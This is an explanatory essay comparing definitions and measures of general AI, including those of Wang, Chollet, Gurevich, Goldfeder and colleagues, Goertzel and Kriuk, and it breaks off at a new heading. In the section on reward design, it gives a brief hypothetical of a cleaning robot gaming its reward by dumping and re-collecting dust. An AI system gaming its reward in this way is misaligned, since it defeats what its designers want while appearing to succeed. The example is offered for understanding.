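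A system has sufficient knowledge for a problem if it knows a procedure that solves the problem perfectly, and sufficient resources if it has enough time to run that procedure. An ordinary sorting program has both. Wang thinks such programs have great practical value but no intelligence. He thinks intelligence is for problems where a system lacks sufficient knowledge or resources, and he requires such a system to be finite, operate in real time, and be open to new tasks.

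A finite system has roughly constant speed and memory and must ration them. This condition excludes designs that assume unlimited computing power, such as AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which he designed along the same lines as universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter had considered adding resource limits to their definition but judged the idea "either superfluous, or wrong", because people do not normally judge something's intelligence relative to the resources it uses. Wang disagrees, arguing that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit and that few people would call it intelligent to work through every possibility and pick the best.

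When a system works in real time, new tasks can arrive at any moment, even while it is busy, and an answer loses value the longer it takes. A program that must finish one problem before accepting the next does not work in real time. Wang says that GPS, the 1959 problem solver, did not work in real time. It also never revised the rules of thumb that guided its search.

An open system accepts tasks with any content, as long as they come in a form it can take in, so it can't succeed by accepting only the tasks it already knows how to do. This condition brings Wang's definition of intelligence close to a definition of generality. But the makers of a chess program that can take in only chess positions could claim that it is open, because it accepts every task it can receive. To exclude such a program, one has to specify how wide a range of forms a system must accept, and Wang allows that every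 system has some limits on that range.

Wang also restricts "adaptation" to changes that happen within the lifetime of a single system and depend on that system's past experience, so the evolution of a species does not count. An attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. For example, a system that adjusts its behaviour sensibly in the light of its past has adapted, even if the world then changes so that the adjustment makes things worse.

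Under this definition, the opposite of intelligence is "having a constant and invariant ability", which people call instinct in animals and computation in computers. Wang accepts that a fixed ability is often better, since an instinctive system is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. In a completely unpredictable environment, neither instinct nor intelligence is useful.

This is helpful to someone deciding what kind of system to build, and Wang has used it to design a reasoning system. It is less helpful for comparing two systems that both adapt. Wang regards intelligence as a matter of degree, but his definition gives no scale for measuring it. Because unsuccessful attempts also count, a system that kept adjusting but hardly ever improved would seem to satisfy the definition.

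### Chollet's measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, proposed a scale and objected to the habit of judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. He argued that developers can make a system as skilled at a task as they like by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data. People can reasonably infer that a strong human chess player is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have learned it with an ability they could have used to learn something else. A chess program's skill may instead come from the intelligence of the engineers who wrote it.

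Chollet defines intelligence as "the rate at which a learner turns its experience and priors into new skills", provided the skills are valuable and involve some uncertainty. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it is given the task.

Chollet's formal definition has three parts: a task, a skill program and an intelligent system. The task produces situations, scores the responses and returns feedback. In the earlier example of a new seven-by-seven board game, a situation is a position and a response is a move. The skill program takes in a situation and gives a response, and it captures what the system can do at that task at one moment. The intelligent system produces skill programs and updates itself from the feedback. In Chollet's example, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a skill program.

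During training, the system produces a skill program, which responds to a situation. The task returns a score and feedback, and the system updates itself and produces a new program. When training ends, the last program responds to new situations without the system's help. The program's average score over many such evaluations is its skill. High skill is therefore a property of the program, and evaluating the system means asking what it needed to produce that program.

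Chollet measures those needs in bits, using the length of the shortest program that produces something, which he writes as H. Legg and Hutter used the same quantity to weight environments. Chollet also uses a relative version, H(a | b), which is the length of the shortest program that produces a given b as input. For example, the second edition of a textbook might take millions of bits to write out in full, but someone who already has the first edition needs only the list of changes.

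Let S be the shortest skill program that performs well enough at the task. The priors are the share of S that the system already contains when training starts:

P = (H(S) − H(S | system at start)) / H(S)

Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. At each step, one asks how much the latest data could have reduced the system's remaining distance from S, and then adds up the steps:

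E = Σ [H(S | system at step t) − H(S | system and data at step t)] / H(S)

Irrelevant data adds nothing to E, and neither does information the system has already absorbed. But if a slow learner fails to absorb a piece of information, that information counts again the next time it appears.

Generalization difficulty is how far the task requires a system to go beyond its training. Let R be the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training. Then:

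GD = H(S | R and system at start) / H(S)

If R is already good enough for the fresh situations, GD is zero. (Chollet's prose describes GD as the fraction of S that R and the system "explain", but the formula gives the fraction they leave unexplained.)

He uses points on a line to show why R may not be good enough. A learner sees that −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true". One of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above zero". This rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is labelled "true". It had discarded the exact positions of the first two points, which turned out to matter. A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly, because it is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

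The whole measure is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)]

Here θ is the level of skill required at a task, and ω is the value that the person measuring places on reaching it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback, and p(C) is its probability. The sum includes only curricula that bring the system to the required skill, so a system that reaches it half the time scores lower than one that always does.

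In a simplified example with invented numbers, two systems learn the board game by playing it, and both always end up winning seventy games in a hundred. The value, required skill and generalization difficulty are the same for both.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest adequate program | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Relevant information at the start | 200 bits | 200 bits |
| New relevant information received | 300 bits | 2,300 bits |
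| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| GD / (P + E) | 1.0 | 0.2 |

System B can receive 2,300 bits about a 1,000-bit program because it has to see the same information many times to learn it. A capability definition rates the two systems equally, while Chollet's measure rates A five times higher. A third system, whose engineers built in a complete winning strategy, would win just as often but score almost nothing on Chollet's measure. Its priors are close to 1, and its generalization difficulty is close to 0 because it already contains the solution.

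To keep the measure simple, Chollet assumes that the system starts each task with only its original priors. A system that learned each task quickly and then forgot it would therefore lose no points for forgetting. Hendrycks and colleagues would deny that such a system is general, and it does not fit well with Wang's description of a system that keeps learning from its experience. Chollet says his definitions could be extended to learning over a lifetime.

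### Why nobody can compute it

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue between the logician Yuri Gurevich and a former student, is in large part about Chollet's mathematics. Gurevich likes the idea of skill-acquisition efficiency but finds Chollet's formalization of it unconvincing.

Gurevich's first objection concerns the language used to measure the length of programs. Chollet notes that changing the language changes H by at most a constant, which mathematicians usually treat as harmless. But his measure uses ratios, and adding the same constant to the top and bottom of a ratio can change it greatly. Gurevich gives an example in which H(S | R) is 1 bit and H(S) is 100 bits, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In another language, where every length is a million bits greater, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is very nearly the maximum of 1.

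A defender could answer that nobody would choose such a wasteful language, and Gurevich's student suggests choosing one with as little built-in information as possible. The constant also matters less for long programs. If the shortest solution takes a billion bits and changing the language adds a thousand, the ratio changes by at most about one part in a million. The objection is therefore most serious for tasks with short solutions, such as small puzzles.

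Gurevich's second objection is that no program can compute H for every input. Legg and Hutter's measure has the same problem, and choosing a good language doesn't remove it. Chollet had hoped that researchers could use "a computable approximation" of his formula as a target. Gurevich answers that no computable function can stay within any fixed distance of H. Compressing a file gives an upper limit, but there is no general way to find out how much shorter the shortest program is. Since P, E and GD all depend on H, nobody can calculate any of them exactly for a real system.

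Gurevich concludes that the mathematics is best taken as inspiration, and that Chollet's approach doesn't really depend on it. That seems right. Chollet's practical advice for fair comparisons is to choose tasks that all the systems can learn, fix a level of skill they can all reach, make sure that they start with similar knowledge, and see which needs the least experience. An experimenter can try to do all of this without computing H. (Chollet's own attempt was a set of visual puzzles called ARC.)

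Gurevich also reports a doubt from the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, who won the 2010 Turing Award. Valiant accepts that Chollet has a model, but asks which real-world phenomenon it corresponds to. One possible answer would be to show that systems which score well on a test of learning also learn quickly in practical use. Chollet asks for this kind of evidence when he says that a good test should come with evidence of how well it predicts success on real tasks.

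### Adaptation speed

The most recent proposal of this kind comes from Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, Yann LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv, who want to drop the word "general" altogether. In their February 2026 paper, they sort definitions by scope and by whether the AI can already do tasks or can learn to do them. They firmly favor definitions based on learning. They argue that a checklist of skills can never be complete, whereas a definition based on learning gives researchers an obvious thing to measure, how fast the system adapts to a new task.

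They call their goal Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, or SAI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks humans cannot do. It doesn't need to have all these skills at once. They suggest two technical routes to SAI, training on unlabelled data and using "world models" that let a system predict the results of its actions, but the definition doesn't require either.

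They consider Chollet's definition the closest to theirs, but they don't want to call what it measures "general", and they reject his view that researchers should measure progress specifically against human intelligence. They think human scores are a poor guide because systems that improve by playing against themselves or exploring simulations can surpass people without imitating them. Yet their definition also uses a human standard, since SAI has to exceed humans at every human task.

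Learning speed can be measured by time or by the amount of practice needed. Suppose one system learns a board game by playing ten million games against itself in an hour, while another needs only fifty games but takes a week. The first takes less time, but the second learns far more from each game. Most people would choose the first for a board game and the second for surgery, where each practice case involves a patient. Goldfeder and colleagues refer to adaptation time in one place and to speed and efficiency under realistic resource constraints in another, without specifying a unit. Chollet chose information as his measure, and listed computing, time, energy and risk as alternatives that others might have reason to prefer.

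### Are people general?

Many people think of general AI as AI that can learn what people can learn. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people are specialists. Evolution shaped humans for survival in the physical world, so walking and seeing feel easy to us although they are hard for computers. We are poor at many tasks that did not matter to our ancestors, and we can't perceive these blind spots.

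Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, yet it is not particularly hard to write a program that plays much better, so they conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards. The example is weaker than it appears because it concerns the level of skill a person finally reaches. Carlsen learned a game that none of his ancestors needed for survival, which counts in favour of human generality on a learning definition.

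*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length a better argument from LeCun. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting them in a newborn child and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. All the information still arrives, but points that were neighbours in the image no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is certain that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. This is only a thought experiment, but it does concern learning, and suggests that human vision depends on an assumption built into the brain about which signals belong together.

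Yampolskiy quotes several similar observations from Chollet. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points, but when they have to find the longest route, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point. They also effectively cannot handle spaces of four or more dimensions.

In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, disputed LeCun's claim, made on a podcast, that there is no such thing as general intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. Hassabis wrote that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in the kind of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.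 A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can carry out any computation, and Hassabis considers brains and today's large AI models to be approximate Turing machines. He also responded to the chess example, saying he found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

Goldfeder and colleagues say they are not confusing the two, since in their view humans have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, a person with limited memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

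Neither standard helps much in deciding which systems are general. The standard Hassabis uses is too easy to meet. A 1980s home computer with unlimited time and memory could carry out any computation, and a program that tried every possible rule in turn would eventually find any rule a computer can express, but nobody would call either one general AI. No physical system could meet the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to humans. A future SAI would also have limited memory and time, so, like humans, it could handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

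Chollet offers more useful terms in another passage that Yampolskiy quotes. He calls a system general if it can adapt across the range of tasks that fall within human experience, and admits that this is general only "in a limited sense". Universality would extend to any task that something could practically tackle in our universe. By these definitions, people are general but not universal. LeCun and Hassabis could both accept that and still disagree about whether to call it generality.

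Much of the dispute with LeCun may be about the word "AGI". A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* observed that LeCun denies that AGI exists but expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. Most people would call that AGI. Yampolskiy agrees with LeCun that humans are not general, but he keeps the term. He counts an agent as general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn, so by his definition AGI and superintelligence are the same thing.

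### The No Free Lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with David Wolpert and William Macready's No Free Lunch theorem from 1997. According to the theorem, any two methods of searching for a good solution perform equally well on average across all possible problems. A method that does better than chance on some problems must therefore do worse than chance on others.

A similar result for prediction shows how this works. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each day, and a learner has seen it on for three days running. For every history in which the lamp is on again on the fourth day, there is another, identical up to then, in which it is off. If all histories count equally, predicting "on" and predicting "off" will each be right exactly half the time, so the three days of observation don't help the learner predict the fourth.

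The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends on weighting all possible problems equally. In the passage Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet points out that the problems people meet are not spread evenly over all possible problems, because our universe has particular laws of physics. For example, lamps that have been on for three days tend to stay on. Yampolskiy also cites work by Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that deep neural networks succeed partly because the laws of physics tend to produce simple patterns that these networks represent well. In a world with such patterns, one learner can be better than another at nearly everything people care about.

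Yampolskiy suggests a different way around the theorem, which is to give an AI system many algorithms and have it choose the right one for each problem. The theorem still applies, because a rule for choosing among algorithms is itself an algorithm and does no better than any other when averaged over every possible problem.

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish systems that adapt from systems that arrive with their skills ready, but the theorem limits both, because it is about methods that search and learn. No system could adapt quickly to every possible task. SAI avoids this problem because it covers only human tasks and other useful ones, and a definition of AGI with the same restriction would avoid it too.

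Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a specialist should outperform it. That would follow if tasks had nothing in common, but a person who has learned algebra doesn't start from nothing in physics. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share an underlying structure, and add that it can also do harm when they compete for a model's capacity. Experiments would have to determine which effect is larger, since the theorem has no bearing on it.

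Their evidence for specialization is more practical. AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins, made dramatic progress by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at proteins, unless it had specialized parts inside it. Some large models already send different inputs to different parts of the network. This exception matters for the definition of general AI because a system that contains a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, and sends each request to the right one, is still a single system that does both for its users.

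### Choosing the tasks

Evaluators have to choose which tasks to test when they measure learning speed, just as they do when they measure capability. Suppose one system learns a new card game in ten minutes and a new dialect in a month, while another takes a week to learn the game and three days to learn the dialect. Which system learns faster overall depends on how many card games and how many dialects the test includes.

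Chollet acknowledges this. His measure applies to a stated scope of tasks, and he calls the values people place on those tasks subjective. Systems can be compared only over the same scope. Because the formula takes an average, a system that learned chess variants very efficiently but could learn nothing else would get a high score over a scope containing only chess variants. A high score shows that a system learns efficiently within the scope, but someone still has to decide how wide the scope must be for the system to count as general.

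Goldfeder and colleagues limit SAI to tasks that have "utility". They mention economic value and agreement within society as possible ways of defining utility, but leave the choice to others because they consider it largely separate from their argument. The choice still affects measurement. The claim that a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task covers as many tasks as the claim that it already exceeds them, and in either case an evaluator could test only a sample.

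A learning test can make a small sample of tasks more informative. If a system plays a familiar game well, its developers may have trained it on that game for months, so the result is a poor guide to how well it would play another. Quickly learning a game it has never encountered is better evidence that it would learn the next one quickly too. This inference depends on the game being new to the developers as well as the system, because developers who already know the rules can design the system with them in mind.

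## Definitions by whether people or the system do the adapting

Some definitions classify an AI system by who adapts it when its task or setting changes. A system is narrow if people have to rework it each time, and it becomes more general as it does more of that work itself. By this definition, a tax program that needs new code whenever the tax rules change is narrow, while a program that could read the new rules and apply them, as an accountant does, would be more general.

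### Goertzel's criterion

In *Artificial General Intelligence: Concept, State of the Art, and Future Prospects* (2014), Ben Goertzel surveyed researchers' definitions of AGI. He thought full human-level AI might be fairly easy to recognise, for example if a robot could graduate from school, but that measures of partial progress were still controversial. One possible measure is how much human help a system needs.

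In *Generative AI vs. AGI*, Goertzel (2023) wrote that if someone slightly changes a narrow system's context or the specification of its behaviour, "some level of human reprogramming or reconfiguration is generally necessary" for the system to stay as intelligent as it was. He added that people can adapt themselves to changes in their goals or circumstances, and that they carry over what they learned elsewhere. The section containing this passage draws on an encyclopedia article he wrote years earlier.

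The idea is older than that. Peter Voss, who took part in the discussions that produced the name AGI, wrote *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) as a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book, whose working title was then "Real AI". In it, he called for a system that could acquire a very wide range of knowledge and skills autonomously and improve its own abilities through "self-directed learning". In 2007 Goertzel described an AGI system as one able to reflect on itself and "to creatively learn and adapt". Wang and Goertzel's 2012 description required breadth and generalization to new areas, but did not specify how much help the system may have in achieving them.

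In a 1958 passage quoted by Chollet, R. M. Friedberg wrote that people who want a machine to translate or to run an organisation must either work out exactly how to do these things and tell the machine, or build a machine that "can do things without being told precisely how".

These definitions depend on who does the adapting, not on how quickly or efficiently it happens. Suppose a warehouse moves all its shelves overnight. One robot stands idle until a technician draws it a new map, which takes ten minutes. Another drives around for two days and works out the new layout unaided. The first robot is back at work much sooner, but a technician did its adapting. Similarly, a program might learn to recognise a new product from only five photographs and still need an engineer to notice the product, take the photographs and start the training each time.

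Goertzel judged the language models of 2023 to be narrow, although he admitted that they don't look it, and suggested calling them "closed-scope" instead. Their scope is some part of the tasks that people have demonstrated on the internet. This is broad compared with what any individual knows, but limited by what people knew when the model was trained. Humans go beyond such limits, he wrote, since a century ago nobody had any idea how to do many of the tasks now found online.

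That verdict doesn't follow from the reprogramming criterion alone. A user who asks a chatbot for a summary and then for a translation has changed the task considerably without anyone reprogramming the chatbot. Goertzel can answer that both tasks were inside the closed scope from the start. But then the criterion applies only to tasks outside that scope, and applying it requires knowing what the system and its makers had already encountered.

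### New to the system, or new to its developers

Chollet defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones, and he distinguishes two kinds. One is system-centric generalization, a learning system's ability to handle situations it has not itself encountered. In his example, an engineer trains a classification algorithm on labelled images and measures its generalization by its error rate on images outside the training set.

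Developer-aware generalization is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. Chollet imagines an engineer who studies a set of images and writes fixed rules to classify them. The program never learns, so in a sense every image is new to it, including those the engineer studied. A fair measure of its generalization is therefore its error rate on images the engineer had not seen. Chollet notes that the two kinds of generalization are the same if the developer counts as part of the system.

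A learning system can also contain its developer's knowledge. For example, an engineer who knows that a cat is still a cat in the corner of a picture can design a network that treats every part of the picture alike. Developer-aware generalization takes this knowledge into account, but system-centric generalization does not.

By 2019 researchers had begun testing game-playing programs on levels that had not appeared in training, using games such as CoinRun and Obstacle Tower. The levels were new to the program, but the developers knew the game and had the software that generates its levels, so they could produce as much practice material as they liked. Chollet considered this a test of one familiar task with new examples.

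Chollet also grades generalization by how far it reaches. A tic-tac-toe program that runs through every possible position shows none, because nothing in the game can be new to it. An image classifier that correctly labels new pictures of cats and dogs shows "local" generalization. A system with "broad" generalization handles a whole category of tasks and environments "without further human intervention", including situations its creators could not have foreseen. A car that could drive itself anywhere would be an example. "Extreme" generalization covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he thought that arguably no AI system had reached even the broad level.

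He credits humans with extreme generalization in both senses. A person adapts quickly to situations that are new to them, and people today also handle situations that never arose during human evolution. Evolution takes the place of the developer in this comparison.

The developer-aware standard is stricter and more useful for this topic, but it requires finding out what the developers knew. That is easy when one engineer has looked through a hundred images, but much harder when a large company trains a model on more text than its staff could ever read. A task may then be new to everyone at the company and still be in the training data.

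### Buying skill

Chollet considers the developer because he thinks developers can give a system skill at almost any task they know about in advance, either by building in priors or by supplying training data.

Psychologists assume that people who take an intelligence test have not seen the questions before. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that could solve geometric puzzles like those in such tests. Chollet argues that in cases like this the developers solve the abstract form of the problem themselves and then write the solution into the program. He makes the same point about a chatbot whose engineer has specified an answer for each expected question. Nobody would expect it to answer a question the engineer had not thought of.

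Chollet uses a very simple learning system to explain how developers can improve a system's skill by adding data. The system stores every situation it has seen together with a suitable action. When it meets a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and repeats the action. This system hardly generalizes at all, and more data doesn't change that. Even so, its results would improve as developers added examples, and with enough of them it could master any task for which developers can generate unlimited data, such as a video game. It would still be useless at the next game until somebody gave it examples from that game.

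His main real-world example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players at a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters out of more than 100. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found ways within days to beat it reliably. A human champion can also lose to a surprising strategy, at least at first, but the reliability of these wins suggests that the program did not adjust to the strategies that were beating it.

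Chollet cites a finding that 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn to drive simply by copying examples. Games are cheaper to simulate than roads, so skill at a game may depend more on the developers' budget than skill at driving would.

He thinks skill that comes from developers' preparation still has value. Someone who only wants a machine to play chess should judge it by how well it plays. He objects only when people take the result as progress towards general AI. He allows that a program trained on data may be intelligent, since learning is necessary for acquiring new skills, but he doesn't count its score on a task its developers prepared for as evidence of intelligence.

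### The AI effect

Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, noticed that people stopped calling tasks "intelligent" once computers could do them. Whenever someone got a computer to play good checkers or solve a simple problem, she wrote, there was "a chorus of critics to say, 'that's not thinking'". This is known as the AI effect. In McCorduck's view, the critics change the standard for intelligence after a computer meets it.

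Chollet thinks this reading confuses a process with its product. The intelligence went into writing the chess program, and he compares the finished program to the ink and paper of a written proof. He says a machine's skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range.

Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 is the obvious case. Deep Blue won mostly by searching through possible moves. Many people had assumed that a machine would need the same abilities as human players. Based on studies of those players, Allen Newell, who helped create the General Problem Solver, had written in 1973 that chess involves planning, evaluation, means-ends analysis and several varieties of learning. Researchers had learned how to build a chess machine, but according to Chollet neither the machine nor the knowledge behind it carried over to anything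 except similar board games.

Still, the critics changed their standard after seeing the result, even if they were right about Deep Blue. Serious researchers had expected that a machine would need general abilities to beat the chess champion, and after 1997 they said that chess had been a poor test. It is fairer to state the standard beforehand, as Chollet does when he rules out skill at any fixed task.

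*Extended Intelligence* (2022) offers a different explanation. What counts as human intelligence depends on the setting in which people work, and that setting changes. Once a computer can do the work a task requires, people restrict "human intelligence" to what is left. If this explanation is complete, a task should stop counting as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, regardless of how the machine acquired the skill. If Chollet is right, people should still credit a machine with intelligence if it taught itself chess and many other games its makers had never heard of.

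Chollet's account needs a limit on how much credit goes to the engineers. Engineers also build learning systems, so one could credit them with everything such a system ever learns, and then no machine could count as intelligent. Chollet sets the limit by looking at what happens with an unfamiliar problem, which the engineers who wrote the chess program can take on but the program can't. If a program could do that without them, it would be odd to keep crediting them.

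### Kriuk's definition

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) classifies AI systems by human involvement in adapting them. He calls a system narrow in a given setting if a person has to modify it from outside whenever a change in the setting requires the system to change. The self-published monograph offers definitions and arguments but no new experiments.

Under this definition, a very capable system can be very narrow. Kriuk considers large pretrained models mostly narrow, because people adapt them to each new use by writing prompts, fine-tuning them or choosing which documents they can search. He calls such models "flexible", meaning that people can configure them for many tasks, and reserves "adaptive" for systems that configure themselves.

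Taken literally, Kriuk's definition counts too few systems as narrow. It requires that a person make every change, so a phone keyboard that learns its owner's vocabulary would not be narrow, because it makes one kind of change by itself. He avoids this problem by treating narrowness as a matter of degree, so that a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten.

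Nor does he think that adapting without help is enough to make a system general. A program that solves one family of equations might choose all its own methods and step sizes and be unable to do anything else. Kriuk places such systems in a stage between narrow and general AI, which he names Artificial Adaptive Intelligence. A system belongs to it to the extent that it meets three conditions over some stated range of tasks:

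1. On every task, it performs competitively with a system built and tuned for that task.
2. The hyperparameters that people set do not depend on the task.
3. It reconfigures its own parameters, structure or way of learning, based on properties of the task that it has inferred itself.

Hyperparameters are settings that people choose and the system does not learn from data. A typical example is the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights. The second condition allows fixed settings, so an engineer may build in a rule for choosing the learning rate if the same rule serves every task. The condition is not met if an engineer has to pick a new learning rate for each task.

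A system can be "competitive" under the first condition even if it performs worse than the specialists. Kriuk would consider it an enormous achievement if a system reached 95% of the specialists' performance on a thousand tasks with no human tuning on any of them, even though it would lose every comparison.

Kriuk added the third condition to exclude a model that had learned the whole range of tasks during training and did not adjust when given one of them. "Such a system is not adaptive; it is pretrained," he writes. It is hard to say how much adjustment is enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a thermostat to distinguish responding from learning. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room gets cold, but its rule for doing so may never change. Kriuk accepts in-context learning as a form of reconfiguration, so a model can meet his third condition without any change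 to its weights. It fails the condition if it treats a new task exactly as it would have treated any other input.

### Kriuk's index

Kriuk turns the definition into a number between 0 and 1:

index = (1 − h / h_max) × ρ

Here h is the average number of settings that people must choose to apply the system to a task, and h_max is the same average for a fully hand-tuned specialist system. The ratio ρ is the system's performance divided by the specialist's, averaged over the tasks.

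Take a system that needs 5 human-set parameters where the specialist needs 50, and that performs 95% as well. The first factor is 1 − 5/50, or 0.9, and the index is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Some other cases, also with invented numbers, show how the formula behaves:

| System | h | h_max | ρ | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive system | 5 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Frozen model with no settings | 0 | 50 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
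| Weaker frozen model with no settings | 0 | 50 | 0.86 | 0.860 |
| Adaptive system, simpler specialist | 5 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Adaptive system, fussier specialist | 5 | 200 | 0.95 | 0.926 |

The frozen model scores higher than the adaptive system, even when its performance is 9 percentage points lower, because it requires nothing from its user. Under Kriuk's third condition, neither frozen model is adaptive. The formula contains only h, h_max and ρ and leaves out that condition, so anyone who uses the index has to check separately whether the system adjusts to its tasks.

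The last two rows describe the same system as the first and differ only in the specialist. A researcher can therefore get a high score by choosing a specialist with unusually many settings.

Kriuk later gives a second version of the index. For each of the system's settings, an evaluator estimates how far the system chooses the value to suit the task, from 0 if a person or a default fixes it to 1 if the system does. The index is the average of these estimates, weighted by how much each setting matters. For example, suppose a system has four settings, with weights of 2 for its architecture, 1 for its learning rate, 0.7 for its batch size (how many examples it processes at once) and 0.3 for its random seed. If a person chooses the architecture and the system chooses the rest, the index is (1 + 0.7 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.5. With equal weights it would be 0.75.

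This is an improvement, since choosing an architecture is a bigger decision than choosing a random seed. But people have to supply the weights and the estimates, and the formula no longer includes performance. Kriuk says an adaptive system should also match its predecessor's performance, so evaluators now need two numbers. He recommends using the index to compare systems or versions, and calls its original version "intentionally crude".

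### What a count of settings leaves out

Fewer settings don't always mean less human work. Kriuk acknowledges that developers can game his count by moving settings into constants that people choose at training time. He also points out that decisions that no person makes usually come from a default or an automated search. People still have to choose the default, or decide what the search should try and for how long.

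His rules for defaults conflict. Under the second condition, a constant that stays the same across tasks does not count against a system. But he later tells evaluators to count defaults, such as a setting a developer picked in 2017, as human decisions unless the system chooses them afresh. If the earlier system with 5 adjustable settings also has 45 fixed defaults, its h is 5 under the second condition and 50 under the later instructions. The higher count lowers its index from 0.855 to zero, unless the evaluator also recounts the specialist's defaults.

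Data selection is even harder to count. A team might spend six months deciding which documents a model should train on. In Kriuk's formula, this work could appear as one setting, like a batch size someone picked in a minute, or not appear at all. The second version could give it a large weight, but the evaluator would have to know how long the work took.

The design of rewards has the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward, but people have to decide what earns it. If a cleaning robot gets a point for every gram of dust it collects, it can score well by emptying its bag on the floor and collecting the same dust again. Its designers may spend longer discovering this and rewriting the reward than they spent setting all the numbers in the training software.

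Kriuk says that this sort of work has not shrunk as models have grown. His examples include data curation, reward modelling, safety tuning and evaluation design. He claims, without giving figures, that building and running a leading model in 2026 takes orders of magnitude more people than a narrow model did in 2016. But people would want to do some of this work for any system, however well it adapted. For example, someone who decides what a cleaning robot should be rewarded for is partly teaching it to clean and partly telling it what they want, and only the teaching is a sign that the robot is narrow.

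The index counts what it takes to put a system to work on a task, but not what it takes to maintain the system as the world changes. Kriuk describes a model that a team of five engineers retrains every quarter. It seems from outside to run by itself, but he regards it as a partly automated process that depends on the engineers' labour. To measure this maintenance, an evaluator would have to count human interventions over about a year of use.

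There are good reasons to leave the adapting to people. As Kriuk says, a system that stays fixed until someone changes it is easier to test, and regulators in medicine, finance and transport rely on being able to put a limit on its error rate. A system that rewrites its own behaviour may no longer behave as it did when they tested it. So a hospital could sensibly prefer the narrower of two systems.

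### The board game after a rule change

All four versions of the language model that learned the seven-by-seven board game won 70% of their games. The designer now changes a rule so that the player who used to win loses.

| How the model learned the game | What happens after the change | Who adapts it |
|---|---|---|
| A game program in the harness | An engineer edits the part of the program that decides who has won | The engineer |
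| Fine-tuning | An engineer generates games under the new rule and trains the model again | The engineer, using the training procedure |
| Rules and advice in a prompt | A user corrects the rules and rewrites the advice | The user, perhaps with the model |
| Play | The model starts losing positions that used to win, and changes how it plays | The model |

The game program and the fine-tuned model are both narrow by Goertzel's criterion, since each needs an engineer to adapt it after a small change, though the amount of work may differ a lot. The program searches through possible moves, so it can find good moves under the new rule once an engineer has corrected a line or two. The fine-tuned model needs several thousand new games, and until it is trained on them it will keep playing skilfully for a result that now counts as a loss.

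The prompted model is difficult to classify. Kriuk would call it narrow because a person has to prompt it again, but a human player would also need to be told the new rule, and nobody would call that player narrow for it. The classification should depend on how much the user has to write. If the user corrects only the sentence about winning, and the model works out for itself that holding the centre is a bad idea, the model has done most of the adapting. If the user also has to replace the whole page of advice, the user has done most of it. Counting settings would miss this difference, because the user changes one prompt in both cases.

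The model that learned by playing gets no message about the new rule. It has to detect from its results that something has changed, and then work out what. Someone who knew the new rule did help by changing the harness to announce the right winner, but that person did not modify the model. If the model needs three hundred games to recover, it will do badly on a definition based on learning, but it will still be the least narrow of the four when judged by who does the adapting.

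## Whether training, prompting and tooling count as the system's own adaptation

The model that learned the board game by playing handled the new rule by itself, but its weights didn't change. It used a record of wins and losses that the harness kept in its prompt. The system therefore adapted if it includes the prompt and the harness, but not if it consists only of the weights. Any definition based on who does the adapting must specify what counts as part of the system. Chollet touched on this when he noted that his two kinds of generalization become one if the developer counts as part of the system.

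### Five boundaries

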